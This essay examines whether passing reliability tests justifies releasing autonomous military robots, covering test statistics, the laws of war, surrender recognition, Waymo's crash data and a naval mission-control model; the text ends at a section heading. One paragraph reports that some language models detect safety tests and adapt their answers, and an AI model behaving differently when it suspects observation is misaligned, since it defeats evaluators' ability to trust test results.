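# May a commander release a robot that has proved reliable? The moral question after the technical tests

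## The question: may a commander release a robot that has passed its tests?

Military robots operate at sea, on land and in the air with no person aboard. A human operator steers many of them remotely, moment by moment. Others carry out a task alone once someone has switched them on. Before a robot of the second kind goes on a mission, engineers test it on its task many times, in simulation and in the field, and count its successes. If the robot has a strong record, a commander who needs a mission done must decide whether to *release* it, which means sending it to act without further human approval of each action.

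The decision to release the robot raises three questions that people often treat as one: does the robot work, would its use be lawful, and is the commander justified in releasing it?

Engineers can answer whether a robot works. A robot has *technical qualification* when tests show that it does a specified task reliably under specified conditions. Its reliability is the probability that it does the task correctly in the circumstances the tests covered, and testers state it with a level of confidence because any run of trials is finite. Whether its use is lawful depends heavily on where the robot goes and what it finds there. The same drone might strike a tank lawfully in an empty desert and unlawfully in a crowded market. *Moral qualification* concerns the remaining question of whether it is right to release the robot, given that it is reliable.

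### Why a good test record leaves the moral question open

A reliability figure measures how well a robot does a particular task, and a person chose that task. The war in Ukraine has made this a practical matter. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials and experts had found that a Russian drone flew to a gas station in July 2026, picked its exact target there without a pilot, and killed three civilians. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian industry figure's account of an earlier battlefield test. The Russian drone's developers had trained it to recognise propane tanks. Even if it had recognised them perfectly and had an excellent test record, sending it against a civilian gas station would have been no more justified.

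Even when the task is a good one, a reliability figure gives only the rate of failure, not how much harm a failure does or who suffers it. Suppose a survey robot, a gun defending a ship and an armed drone each work correctly 99 times in 100. When the survey robot fails, its owners lose a water sample. When the gun fails, a missile may hit the crew who relied on it. When the drone fails, it may hit a hospital full of people who never agreed to the risk. Somebody still has to judge whether 99 in 100 is good enough in each case.

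Some objections to release do not depend on the robot making mistakes. A person who thinks that no machine should decide whom to kill would object even to one that never erred, and might be persuaded by a better argument but not by better tests.

George Lucas, a philosopher who taught at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks that talk of ethics has mostly confused the matter. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," Lucas (2013) wrote in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*. In his view, they need to be safe, reliable and programmed to follow the law of war and the orders that tell troops when they may fire. A robot may replace human troops if it complies with those rules at least as reliably as they do in similar circumstances. If it complies better and also lowers the risk to troops, using it becomes morally required.

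That almost reduces the moral question to the technical and legal ones, but not entirely, even by Lucas's own precepts. He assumes the mission is already lawful and morally justified on every other ground, which no test of a robot can establish. He also bars commanders from leaving a decision to attack with lethal force solely to an unmanned system without human oversight, and he makes no exception for systems that test well. That rule needs a justification beyond the unreliability of robots.

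The same gap appears in diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, welcomed a draft United Nations text that would require the targeting functions of autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable. Yet the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asks states to ban any such weapon that targets people. Part of its reasoning concerns error. The ICRC finds it hard to picture realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk unlawful attacks on civilians or on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A better machine could in principle address that worry. But the ICRC also fears that the weapons would spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals, and making them more reliable would not address that.

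### Why "lawful" does not settle it either

Some moral requirements are already law. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can reliably direct at a specific military target, so a robot that fails its tests badly enough may be unlawful. But the law leaves some hard choices open. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, give the example of child soldiers. A soldier attacked by armed children may lawfully shoot back, but many soldiers would still look hard for another way. The paper bases this permission on the soldier's right of self-defence, which is a much weaker justification when the children are attacking a drone.

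The same team is building a scoring system for autonomous weapons that rates law and ethics separately. A number records legal compliance, with 0 for an illegal use, 1 for the minimum that a military lawyer would accept, and higher numbers for anything better. An optional letter records any ethical capability beyond the law, such as a design that deliberately reduces civilian deaths below what the law would tolerate. A robot could therefore meet the legal standard and still receive no letter, though it is unclear whether anyone can measure these things well.

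There is also no treaty specific to these weapons for a commander to follow, though the general laws of war still apply. A group of government experts agreed on possible elements of a treaty and adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference that received the report in November gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty, because of American and Russian opposition.

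### What "autonomous" means

The older, philosophical meaning of "autonomous" is misleading here. For Immanuel Kant, an autonomous being lives by a law it gives itself, which robots do not do. Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, in *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, describe the robot's autonomy as one of means and not of ends, since people assign the goal and the robot senses, plans and acts to reach it with little supervision. They doubt that an army would want a robot with more autonomy than this, because control over a robot's goals is one of the main reasons for using one.

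For the question of release, an autonomous robot is one that acts without a person approving each step. A robot that chooses only the means to a goal can still decide a great deal. If the goal is to destroy enemy vehicles in a valley, choosing the means includes choosing which vehicle to attack, when to attack it, and whether to do so while people are standing next to it.

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that after a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement, a radar echo or another signal, and the weapon applies force when the signal matches a stored profile of a type of target. The user knows the profile but not which object or person will match it, or exactly when and where. A weapon can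 meet the definition without artificial intelligence, as a landmine does. A drone that flies itself to a target a pilot has already picked does not meet it, because only its navigation is autonomous.

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft by government experts, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human operator set the parameters of the target. That seems right as a description, because choosing a kind of thing to attack is a different decision from choosing this truck. Writing the target profile is still a real human decision, and a commander can answer for it.

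### The rules an attack must meet

Three rules of war carry most of the legal argument.

*Distinction* allows attacks only on military targets and never on *non-combatants*, meaning people whom nobody may target. Civilians are non-combatants unless they take a direct part in the fighting. So are medical staff, prisoners, and enemy soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering and have stopped fighting. A soldier who is a lawful target can become a non-combatant within seconds by dropping a rifle and raising both hands. Objects can change status too. A tank is military by its nature, but a civilian bus becomes a military target while it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to its ordinary route.

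*Proportionality* concerns civilians whom an attack would harm without targeting them. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. Some writers, including Arkin and his colleagues, interpret the rule as a ban on using more force than the objective needs. The legal rule is different, because a strike could use the smallest bomb that would achieve its objective and still kill too many bystanders for what it gains.

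*Precautions* are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Attackers have to do what is feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not what they thought.

A pilot about to fire can apply these rules to the scene below, but a commander releasing a weapon must apply them earlier, without knowing which targets it will strike. The ICRC therefore holds that the commander must judge whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active, allowing for changes a careful person could foresee. It adds that nobody can do this without tight limits on the weapon and its surroundings. So the commander has more options than yes or no, since releasing a drone for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea is a different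 decision from releasing it for a day over a city.

### Three cases

Case A involves no weapon. An underwater vehicle leaves on a mission to search one area, take an environmental sample there, search a second area, meet another vehicle in a third and then go to its recovery point. Its orders cover what to do if a step fails and require it to stay clear of shipping. It is under water and out of contact for long stretches, so the commander cannot approve each step. It can still do harm, for instance by colliding with a boat, but its mission includes no attack, so distinction and proportionality hardly apply. An objection to release that still has force in case A must concern delegation to machines in general, while one that loses its force there probably depends on the killing.

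In case B, a warship's captain switches a defensive gun to automatic mode as missiles approach. The US Navy's Phalanx is a gun of this type. The Navy's fact file, *MK 15* (2021), describes a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles that have got through the fleet's other defences, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. At that range the crew has only seconds to act. An operator usually watches such a system and can stop it but does not approve each burst, so this still counts as release. The target is an object that is military by nature, and at sea there may be no civilians nearby. The Phalanx can also engage aircraft with people aboard, but case B covers only missiles.

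Case C, the hard one, comes from Arkin and colleagues. An armed drone flies a set route with authority to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside zones that its commanders have marked out. In the second zone it finds a convoy and correctly identifies it as the enemy's. A regional hospital stands a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people stands to the north, and a single taxi is parked directly to the south. The drone's control system moves to attack.

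Suppose the drone in case C has passed every test of its ability to recognise convoys and is right about this one. Distinction permits an attack on the convoy, at least until someone in it surrenders. Proportionality still depends on how many people are in the apartment building, what the blast would do to the hospital, and how much the convoy matters to the battle that day. The duty to take precautions might require waiting until the vehicles have driven on. The taxi may be empty, or a driver may be asleep in it. The commander knew none of these details when releasing the drone, and had to decide whether to trust it with whatever it found.

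### The positions

Those who favour release argue that if a commander may send out a trained crew on clear orders, the commander may also send out a robot that has qualified for the same task. Some also argue that the commander ought to use the robot if it would harm fewer non-combatants than soldiers would.

Some opponents argue that when a released robot kills the wrong person, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. Others say that a machine cannot exercise judgement or act for reasons, so even a long run of correct results does not qualify it to decide who dies. A third objection is that being killed by a machine wrongs the person, even a soldier whom a human could rightly have shot. Finally, some opponents accept that a particular release may do no wrong, but object to the practice because of how war changes once many commanders release such robots.

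## What a reliability test shows

Both sides of the argument over release assume that the robot has passed its tests. How much a commander can infer from a pass depends on the number of trials, the conditions, and what the testers counted as a success.

### How many successes in a row

The simplest reliability test is the success run, which *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) defines as a series of independent tests without failure. Suppose testers want to show that the armed drone in case C recognises enemy convoys correctly at least 99 times in 100. They show it one group of vehicles after another and score each answer as right or wrong. They need to know how many right answers in a row would be enough.

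Let R be the reliability they want to show. If the drone's true reliability were exactly R, its chance of succeeding n times in a row would be R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A worse drone would have a smaller chance still. The testers therefore choose n so large that a drone no better than R would rarely get through. The confidence level, C, fixes what "rarely" means. At 95% confidence, the chance must be no more than 5%. In symbols:

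Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Now take the natural logarithm of both sides and divide by ln(R). Since R is less than 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

For R = 0.99 and C = 0.95, the required number of trials is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so the drone needs 299 successes in a row. Showing a reliability of 0.999 takes 2,995 successes, and 0.9999 takes 29,956. Each extra nine multiplies the number of trials by about ten. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out a failure rate much above 3/n at 95% confidence.

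The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure. If testers put many drones through it and all of them were less than 99% reliable, no more than about 5 in 100 would pass. Every drone that passed would still be less than 99% reliable, so a pass does not mean that a drone has a 95% chance of being at least 99% reliable. To get a probability for a particular drone, testers must also say how likely they thought each level of reliability was before the trials. This often makes little difference to the number of successes needed. In an example from *reliability and confidence for pass fail data* (2021), about a button that starts a car remotely, showing 80% reliability at 95% confidence takes 14 successes by the formula and 13 with a mild starting assumption. Stronger starting assumptions can change the number a great deal, and someone has to defend them.

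A reliable robot can also fail the test. A drone that is 99.9% reliable would make at least one error in 299 trials about a quarter of the time, so a failed test does not prove that a robot is less than 99% reliable.

What should testers do about a single failure? The success-run formula no longer applies, but a more general one, the cumulative binomial, does. HBK's *cumulative binomial for test design and analysis* describes its use for tests with few or no failures. To allow one failure, testers add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

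Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C

Allowing one failure raises the number of trials needed to show 99% reliability at 95% confidence from 299 to 473. The testers have to choose that plan beforehand. If they planned 299 trials, saw one failure and only then extended the test to 473, a drone that was exactly 99% reliable would have about a 7.6% chance of passing either the original test or the extended one, instead of 5%. Accendo Reliability, an engineering site, likewise warns against changing the confidence level after a failure. Fixing the plan beforehand matters because an army that has paid for a drone has an obvious reason to keep testing until it passes.

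Reliability can also drop quickly when a mission combines several tasks. The underwater vehicle in case A has five jobs. If it does each with 99% reliability and the failures are independent, it completes all five about 95% of the time. A commander who releases a 99% reliable robot on 100 separate missions has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### What the count assumes

Rⁿ gives the right probability only if the trials are independent, the robot stays the same, and the trial conditions match those it will meet in use. A commander cannot safely assume any of these in war.

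If testers fly all 299 trials on one clear afternoon, past the same parked trucks, they won't discover whether fog would blind the drone. Because the flights share the same conditions, they are closer to a single trial than to 299. A hundred drones with identical software also have identical blind spots, so after release an unfamiliar camouflage pattern could fool all of them on the same morning. An average failure rate doesn't measure how likely the drones are to fail together.

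Software updates raise a different difficulty because, strictly, the count applies only to the version tested, and a new version starts from zero. Engineers may have good grounds for thinking that most of the old evidence still applies after a small change, but that is their own judgement and doesn't come from the formula. Armies at war update software often because the enemy keeps adapting, so the robot with the newest software may also have the shortest test record.

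The enemy also makes realistic trials hard to arrange. Unlike fog, an opponent can study a drone and exploit its weaknesses with decoys, jamming or a military truck painted as an ambulance. Testers should hire people to play the opponent, but the results will then hold only against opponents of roughly that skill. The gun in case B is easier to test in this respect because testers can fly substitute missiles at it from many angles over open water. The drone in case C is harder to test because it may have to deal with almost anything that can happen in a town.

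The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that some language models now often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI has said much the same of its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). If such a model ran a robot and behaved differently when it suspected a test, even a very long run of successful tests would be poor evidence of how the robot would behave on a real mission.

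### From errors to wrongful harm

Suppose all the assumptions hold, and the drone's classifier, the software that sorts detected objects into kinds, correctly identifies 99% of military objects and 99% of civilian ones. The drone flies over a valley and meets 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military. It flags 99% of the military objects, or about 10, and wrongly flags 1% of the 990 civilian objects, also about 10, so half of the objects it flags are civilian.

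The drone has not malfunctioned, and its test report was accurate. Civilian objects simply outnumber military ones so heavily that a small error rate among them produces as many flags as a high success rate among the targets. With a different mix of objects, the same classifier gives very different results:

| Military objects among 1,000 | Real targets flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Civilian share of all flags |
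|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 10 | 91% |

A test range may well look like the top row, since testers who want to see whether a drone can find tanks will put out plenty of tanks. A commander who reads "99%" in the report and releases the drone over the valley could expect one flag in a hundred to be wrong, when the actual rate would be one in two. To reduce the civilian share of flagged objects in the valley to one in a hundred, the classifier would have to be right on about 99.99% of civilian objects. Showing that at 95% confidence would require it to classify 29,956 civilian objects in a row without a mistake.

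Classifiers with the same accuracy can also make very different errors. In the valley, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 990 objects out of 1,000, so it too would score 99%. It would harm no civilians, but it would be useless as a weapon. Testers therefore need to report false alarms and missed targets separately.

Even with two separate error rates, a commander cannot tell how often the drone will cause wrongful harm. Some wrongly flagged objects will be empty sheds, and the drone may hold its fire for other reasons. A correct identification can also lead to a wrongful attack, as in case C. To estimate the harm, a commander needs to know how many objects of each kind the drone will meet, how often it fires at what it flags, and who is standing nearby. Calling some of that harm wrongful requires a further judgment. Testers can count simulated civilian deaths, but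 to say how many were *excessive*, they must decide how much the convoy's destruction was worth.

### Reliable for what, where and in whose hands

It is doubtful that a weapon has a reliability of its own if the same drone can be dependable in one valley and dangerous in the next. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood argues that weapons have no such reliability. People should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a particular user employs it, and the place matters as much as the user.

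Wood starts with a simple case, a rifle, and counts only how often it jams. Even then, a single number can't describe the rifle's reliability, which depends on where it is used and who is using it. The rifle may almost never jam in a laboratory, but jam increasingly often in a temperate forest, a tropical forest, a swamp and a sandy desert. A sandstorm can make a dependable rifle undependable within the hour. A trained marine who clears sand from the breech and keeps more from getting in may have fewer jams in the desert than a novice would in the laboratory.

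His other main example is the anti-radiation missile, which destroys radar stations and jammers. It generally locks on to and attacks the strongest radio source within its field of search. It usually cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one, so it may well hit the civilian one if it is fired where both are present. Wood denies that this makes the missile unreliable, because it did what its users should have expected. He places the fault with whoever fired it where it should not have been used.

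Whether one agrees depends on how one describes the task. If the task is to hit the strongest transmitter, the missile does it very well. If the task is to hit only enemy radar, the same behaviour is reliable over a stretch of desert where all the transmitters are military, but hopeless near a city. A test report could truthfully give a very high reliability figure for the first task, and a careless reader could mistake it for a figure for the second.

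Wood argues that the reliability of an autonomous weapon varies with its use, so critics cannot rule out all such weapons as too unreliable to distinguish soldiers from civilians. He suggests, for example, that a robot sent to clear an enemy trench might need no human oversight while it worked, if it were confined to that trench and to a short period. That seems a fair reply to the critics. The same point applies to anyone who calls a weapon "proven" without saying for what use. It also means that a commander cannot apply a reliability figure from one operation to the next without checking that the conditions still match.

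The comparison with the rifle is weaker when it comes to the user. A marine stays with the rifle and can clear a jam, but nobody can fix a robot once a commander has released it out of radio contact. Wood's point still applies in a different form, since robots need people to maintain them, load them, fix their software and counter enemy jamming, and he expects those people's skill to affect the results heavily. But the crew can use that skill only before release, or afterwards through whatever link remains. So the test needs to cover the crew as well as the machine. If the manufacturer's own engineers prepared the drone for every trial, its record is weak evidence of how it will perform when tired conscripts prepare it.

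Wood also warns against comparing a machine's score on a task with a human's. He would instead compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. This comparison is much harder to test, but it is more useful to a commander, who must choose between two combinations of people and equipment for carrying out a mission.

### Surrender, where the score needs a moral judgement

Before testers can mark a robot's response to a soldier right or wrong, they must decide whether the soldier has surrendered, which can be much harder than seeing that a rifle has jammed.

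Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, takes up this problem in *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015). He grants for the sake of argument that robots can tell military objects from civilian ones in at least some settings, and asks whether they could also tell when an enemy has surrendered. He doubts it partly because picking out a soldier is easier than seeing that the soldier has dropped a weapon, left cover and raised both hands. Machine vision has improved a great deal since 2015, so this part of his argument is probably weaker now, but the rest depends less on perception.

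Sparrow treats surrender as a matter of intention. A person who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and intends to signal this so clearly that missing the signal would be negligent or unreasonable. Tank crews typically turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. A submarine may surface and fly a white flag. Infantry have many ways to signal surrender, which differ between countries and kinds of unit. Applying the law also requires judgement, because the rule Sparrow cites, from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, protects anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as out of the fight. Sensors can't record what an attacker should have recognised, so the testers have to decide this for each scene. The robot's 99% score is measured against their decisions.

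If a robot holds its fire whenever it sees raised hands, enemy soldiers can fake surrender each time it appears and pick up their rifles when it has gone. If it discounts signals that look suspicious, it will sometimes kill people who are really surrendering. Testers can measure how often a robot makes each mistake, and engineers can usually make one rarer by letting the other become more common. But more trials can't settle how far to go, because that decision requires weighing the lives of surrendering soldiers against military losses.

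The task would be easier to score if troops surrendered by switching on electronic beacons, an option Sparrow considers. A robot could detect an agreed radio signal very reliably, and testers could check this without arguing over anyone's intentions. But the beacons would solve the problem only if no other form of surrender counted. A soldier whose beacon had broken could then stand in the open with both hands up, and the robot could kill him without this being recorded as an error. Sparrow thinks it more promising to limit autonomous weapons to settings where surrender is rare or clearly signalled, such as combat between aircraft or against submarines, though that would rule out many of the missions for which armies want them.

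Sparrow sets out three possible standards for how well a robot would have to recognize surrender. It might have to do as well as actual soldiers, including careless ones, or as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check. Or it might have to be nearly perfect, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked at all. He thinks that people who justify the rules of war by their results should accept the first standard, and that people who justify them by what we owe to each person should ask for at least the second. He leaves the choice open, and the question of who should make it applies to more than surrender.

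Testers would need different evidence for each standard. To compare a robot with actual soldiers, they would need to know how often soldiers attack people who are surrendering, and armies are unlikely to have good records of that. To compare it with conscientious soldiers, they would need the same figure for those soldiers alone, whom nobody has identified as a separate group. No test can show that a robot is perfect, because if R is 1, then ln(R) is 0, and no finite number of successes is enough. Sparrow accepts this and says that where morality demands perfection, people must in practice settle for something near it.

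### The driverless-car record

Weapons testers can rarely test a robot in war, where it would be used. Developers can test driverless cars on public roads, and the cars' record gives an idea of which questions remain open even with a very large amount of evidence.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault. Human drivers in the same areas had 3.77, so Waymo's rate was 82% lower. Its cars also had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drove most, and for the many injury crashes that people never report to the police.

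Differences that large over that many miles are not due to luck. The size of the benefit varies with place, though, much as Wood would expect. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than people did in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate was much higher in San Francisco. The benefit also depends on which crashes are counted. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million earlier Waymo miles. The institute found 68% fewer crashes that drivers must report to the police, but in Austin Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers'. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both findings can be correct, since they cover different years and different kinds of crash.

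Waymo says that even this record does not yet cover enough miles to compare deaths alone. Under the 3/n rule, if human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports that another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company's cars off the state's freeways, calling their driverless operation there an imminent hazard. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

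All of this is consistent with the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company had driven too few freeway miles to say much about freeways. The incidents would not have counted as injury crashes even on a city street, because no one was hurt. The regulator was worried about what could have happened to the construction workers, and injury counts leave out near misses.

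According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in May, and the company took corrective action. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software to handle closures and construction better before the cars returned to the freeways in the summer. The new version had done little freeway driving when the problem recurred. Waymo's safety figures combine the miles driven by successive releases, which is sensible for measuring the overall effect of the service but doesn't show how well the newest release handles a closed lane.

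Comparing the cars with people also raises Sparrow's question again of which people to use. The 82% figure comes from a comparison with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. In other research, Waymo has compared the cars with a model of a sober, attentive driver, which is close to Sparrow's standard of reasonable effort. But Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. A similar comparison with soldiers would be even harder, because there is no equivalent of annual mileage for decisions to shoot.

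Waymo says that the comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable for its cars, and that it makes that decision separately, before it releases new software. It is right to separate the two. A commander can learn from a test roughly how often a drone will go wrong in the conditions that the testers covered. Even after a million perfect trials, the commander would still have to justify how much risk the people in the apartment building in case C should bear so that an army can destroy a convoy.

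## The case for treating a qualified robot like a qualified subordinate

Commanders already decide whether to trust people to act unsupervised. A naval commander sends a submarine on patrol knowing that for long stretches nobody ashore will see or approve what its captain does. The commander relies on the crew's training and on clear orders, and remains responsible for the result. If that is acceptable with a crew, it may also be acceptable with a robot that meets the same conditions.

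Don Brutzman, Curtis Blais, Duane Davis and Robert McGhee of the US Naval Postgraduate School have worked out this argument in detail and written software to apply it. They have built and tested underwater robots since the 1990s, and they base their model of trust on naval custom.

### What a commander needs from a subordinate

A naval commander is responsible for using a unit properly, whether or not the commander can watch it. The four researchers give three conditions for trusting a unit to work unwatched. It must be trained and qualified for the task. It must understand the order and its own abilities, and either acknowledge the order or reply that it cannot carry it out. While it works, it must be able to tell how the task is going, whether it is still within its limits, and whether it has succeeded or failed.

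These conditions do not require the unit to be human, or the robot to resemble a person in any deep way. The commander's justification for sending out a crew did not depend on supervising it, so lack of supervision alone cannot make it wrong to send out a robot. An opponent has to find some other difference between the crew and the robot.

A robot also needs more than a good test record to meet the conditions. A drone might recognise convoys correctly 999 times in 1,000 and still be unfit for release because it cannot detect when it has drifted out of its permitted zone.

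The four hold people responsible throughout, because they regard a robot as an object, which cannot carry moral responsibility however clever it seems. Anyone who deploys a robot capable of lethal action is liable for what it does, even if they did not foresee it. If the robot's makers led the operator to trust an ability it lacks, the manufacturer or programmer is responsible for the flawed design.

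The four also say that there can be liability only if someone could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, which creates some tension. The two claims are compatible if "unforeseen" covers only what the commander failed to foresee but could have. That reading explains why they put so much work into the robot's orders, since commanders who must answer for a mission need orders that let them foresee its possible outcomes.

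### Case A, written as orders

A human crew could manage case A with five short instructions, one for each step from the first search to the return to the recovery point. If something went wrong, the crew would ask for guidance or use its judgement. The robot can do neither, so its orders must state what to do after every possible result.

A goal can end because the robot achieves it, fails at it, or is about to breach a limit its commander has set. The limits for this mission include staying at least 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres below the surface. The robot must also be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres, stay 1,000 metres away from any it detects, and know its own position accurately enough. Some limits apply to the whole mission and others only to particular goals.

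Separating an imminent breach from a failure lets the commander choose a different response to each. If the vehicle cannot collect its sample, it goes to the recovery point. If collecting the sample would bring it too close to a ship, it moves on to the rendezvous. In *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2017), the third result, imminent breach, also covers a goal that has run out of time and one whose success or failure the robot cannot determine.

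The table gives the full orders. Its last two columns count the different sequences of results that could follow from each goal onwards.

| Goal | After success | After failure | If about to breach a limit | Sequences with two results | Sequences with three results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Goal 4 | 18 | 75 |
| 2. Take a sample in area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | Goal 4 | 10 | 39 |
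| 3. Search area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 8 | 27 |
| 4. Meet the other vehicle | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 5. Go to the recovery point | Mission complete | Abort | Abort | 2 | 3 |

In the simpler version, where each goal either succeeds or fails, the sequences are easiest to count backward from Goal 5, which can end in 2 ways. Goal 4 always leads to Goal 5, so 2 × 2 = 4 sequences start at Goal 4. Goal 3 always leads to Goal 4, so 2 × 4 = 8 start at Goal 3. A successful sample leads to the 8 sequences from Goal 3 and a failed one to the 2 from Goal 5, which makes 10. At the start of the mission, success leads to those 10 and failure to the 8 from Goal 3, for a total of 18. If the vehicle never skipped a goal, five goals with two results each would give 32 sequences.

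A person can go through all 18 sequences, or all 75, one by one before launch. McGhee (2020) did this for the version with three results, typing in each result by hand as if he were the vehicle. He found 25 sequences because he stopped at the order to go to the recovery point. Each of those has three endings, which gives the 75 in the table. A search program listed the same 25.

The method suits only short missions, because ten goals with three possible results each, and no skipping, would give 59,049 sequences. The top-level orders also may not contain loops, since a robot told to repeat a step until it works could go on forever. Such a loop has to sit inside a single goal, with a time limit after which the goal counts as failed.

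Rehearsal can also show that the orders themselves are bad. Brutzman, McGhee and Davis (2012), in *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking*, went through an earlier version of this mission with only six cases. They began to wonder why the vehicle should go home after failing to get a sample in area A when it could try area B. They also wondered why it should carry on after getting a sample, if that was the purpose. A reliability test would not have raised these questions, because a robot that followed the orders perfectly would have passed.

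### The formal definition

The researchers call the top-level controller a *mission execution automaton*. An automaton, in this sense, is a simple mathematical machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them by fixed rules. They define theirs as

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F)

For case A, the symbols mean the following:

- Q is the set of states, here the five goals plus "mission complete" and "abort".
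- Γᵢ is the set of orders the automaton can issue, such as "search area A", and b is a blank order that starts nothing.
- Γᵣ is the set of replies it can receive, here success, failure and imminent breach.
- γ is a rule that gives the order for each state.
- δ is a rule that takes the current state and the reply and gives the next state. The middle columns of the table are this rule written out.
- q₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of states in which the mission ends.

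To include limits, they add a set C of constraints and a rule τ that assigns to each state the constraints in force there.

The automaton issues the order for its current state, waits for a reply, looks up the next state and repeats this until it reaches an end state. The reply can come from a robot, a simulator or a person at a keyboard, so a commander can rehearse the same orders that the robot will later follow.

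The researchers' first vehicle, Phoenix, worked out its missions by logical inference from rules and facts. All its missions in the water succeeded, but the researchers concluded that nobody could in general prove such a program correct. The missions of its successor, Aries, were deliberately primitive, and Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recount in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* how the team could check every possible outcome of them. The team gave up a method that had always succeeded in the water because the people answerable for it couldn't foresee everything it might do.

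Below the automaton, the software is organized like a submarine's crew. The top level chooses the next goal, like the captain. The middle level works out how to search an area, like the watch officers, and the lowest level handles the rudder and sensors, like junior crew. The researchers reject artificial intelligence for the top level but accept it lower down, because the top level has a planned response to each of the three replies it might receive.

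### From lost sailors to armed missions

The 2020 work, which the arms manufacturer Raytheon funded, extends the method to four naval missions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, a robot near its ship helps recover a sailor who has fallen overboard. The others involve following a lifeboat over the horizon, defending a merchant ship from pirates, and guarding a naval force against an enemy who uses deception. Brutzman and colleagues propose that robots qualify for these levels much as sailors do, with a "qualification card" for each class of vehicle.

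The last mission tests more than the order of tasks. An enemy makes a hospital ship give off the electronic signals of a warship. Robots that attack as soon as they detect a threat would hit the hospital ship, which would be a war crime. In the researchers' version, the robots must first identify the vessel and compare the signals with other evidence, and a human must confirm the identification and authorise lethal force. Without authorisation, the robots hold their fire, report the signals, and search for whoever is responsible.

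That is a sensible safeguard, but a robot that has to ask before it shoots has not been released to kill. On its most cautious reading, the proposal therefore supports release in case A but not in case C. But the wording is not entirely consistent, because Brutzman and colleagues also allow humans to authorise attacks in advance and store the authorisation in the robot's memory. Authorising a robot in advance to attack whatever matches a description is releasing it, and the hospital ship shows how an enemy could exploit that.

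### Making the operator accept responsibility

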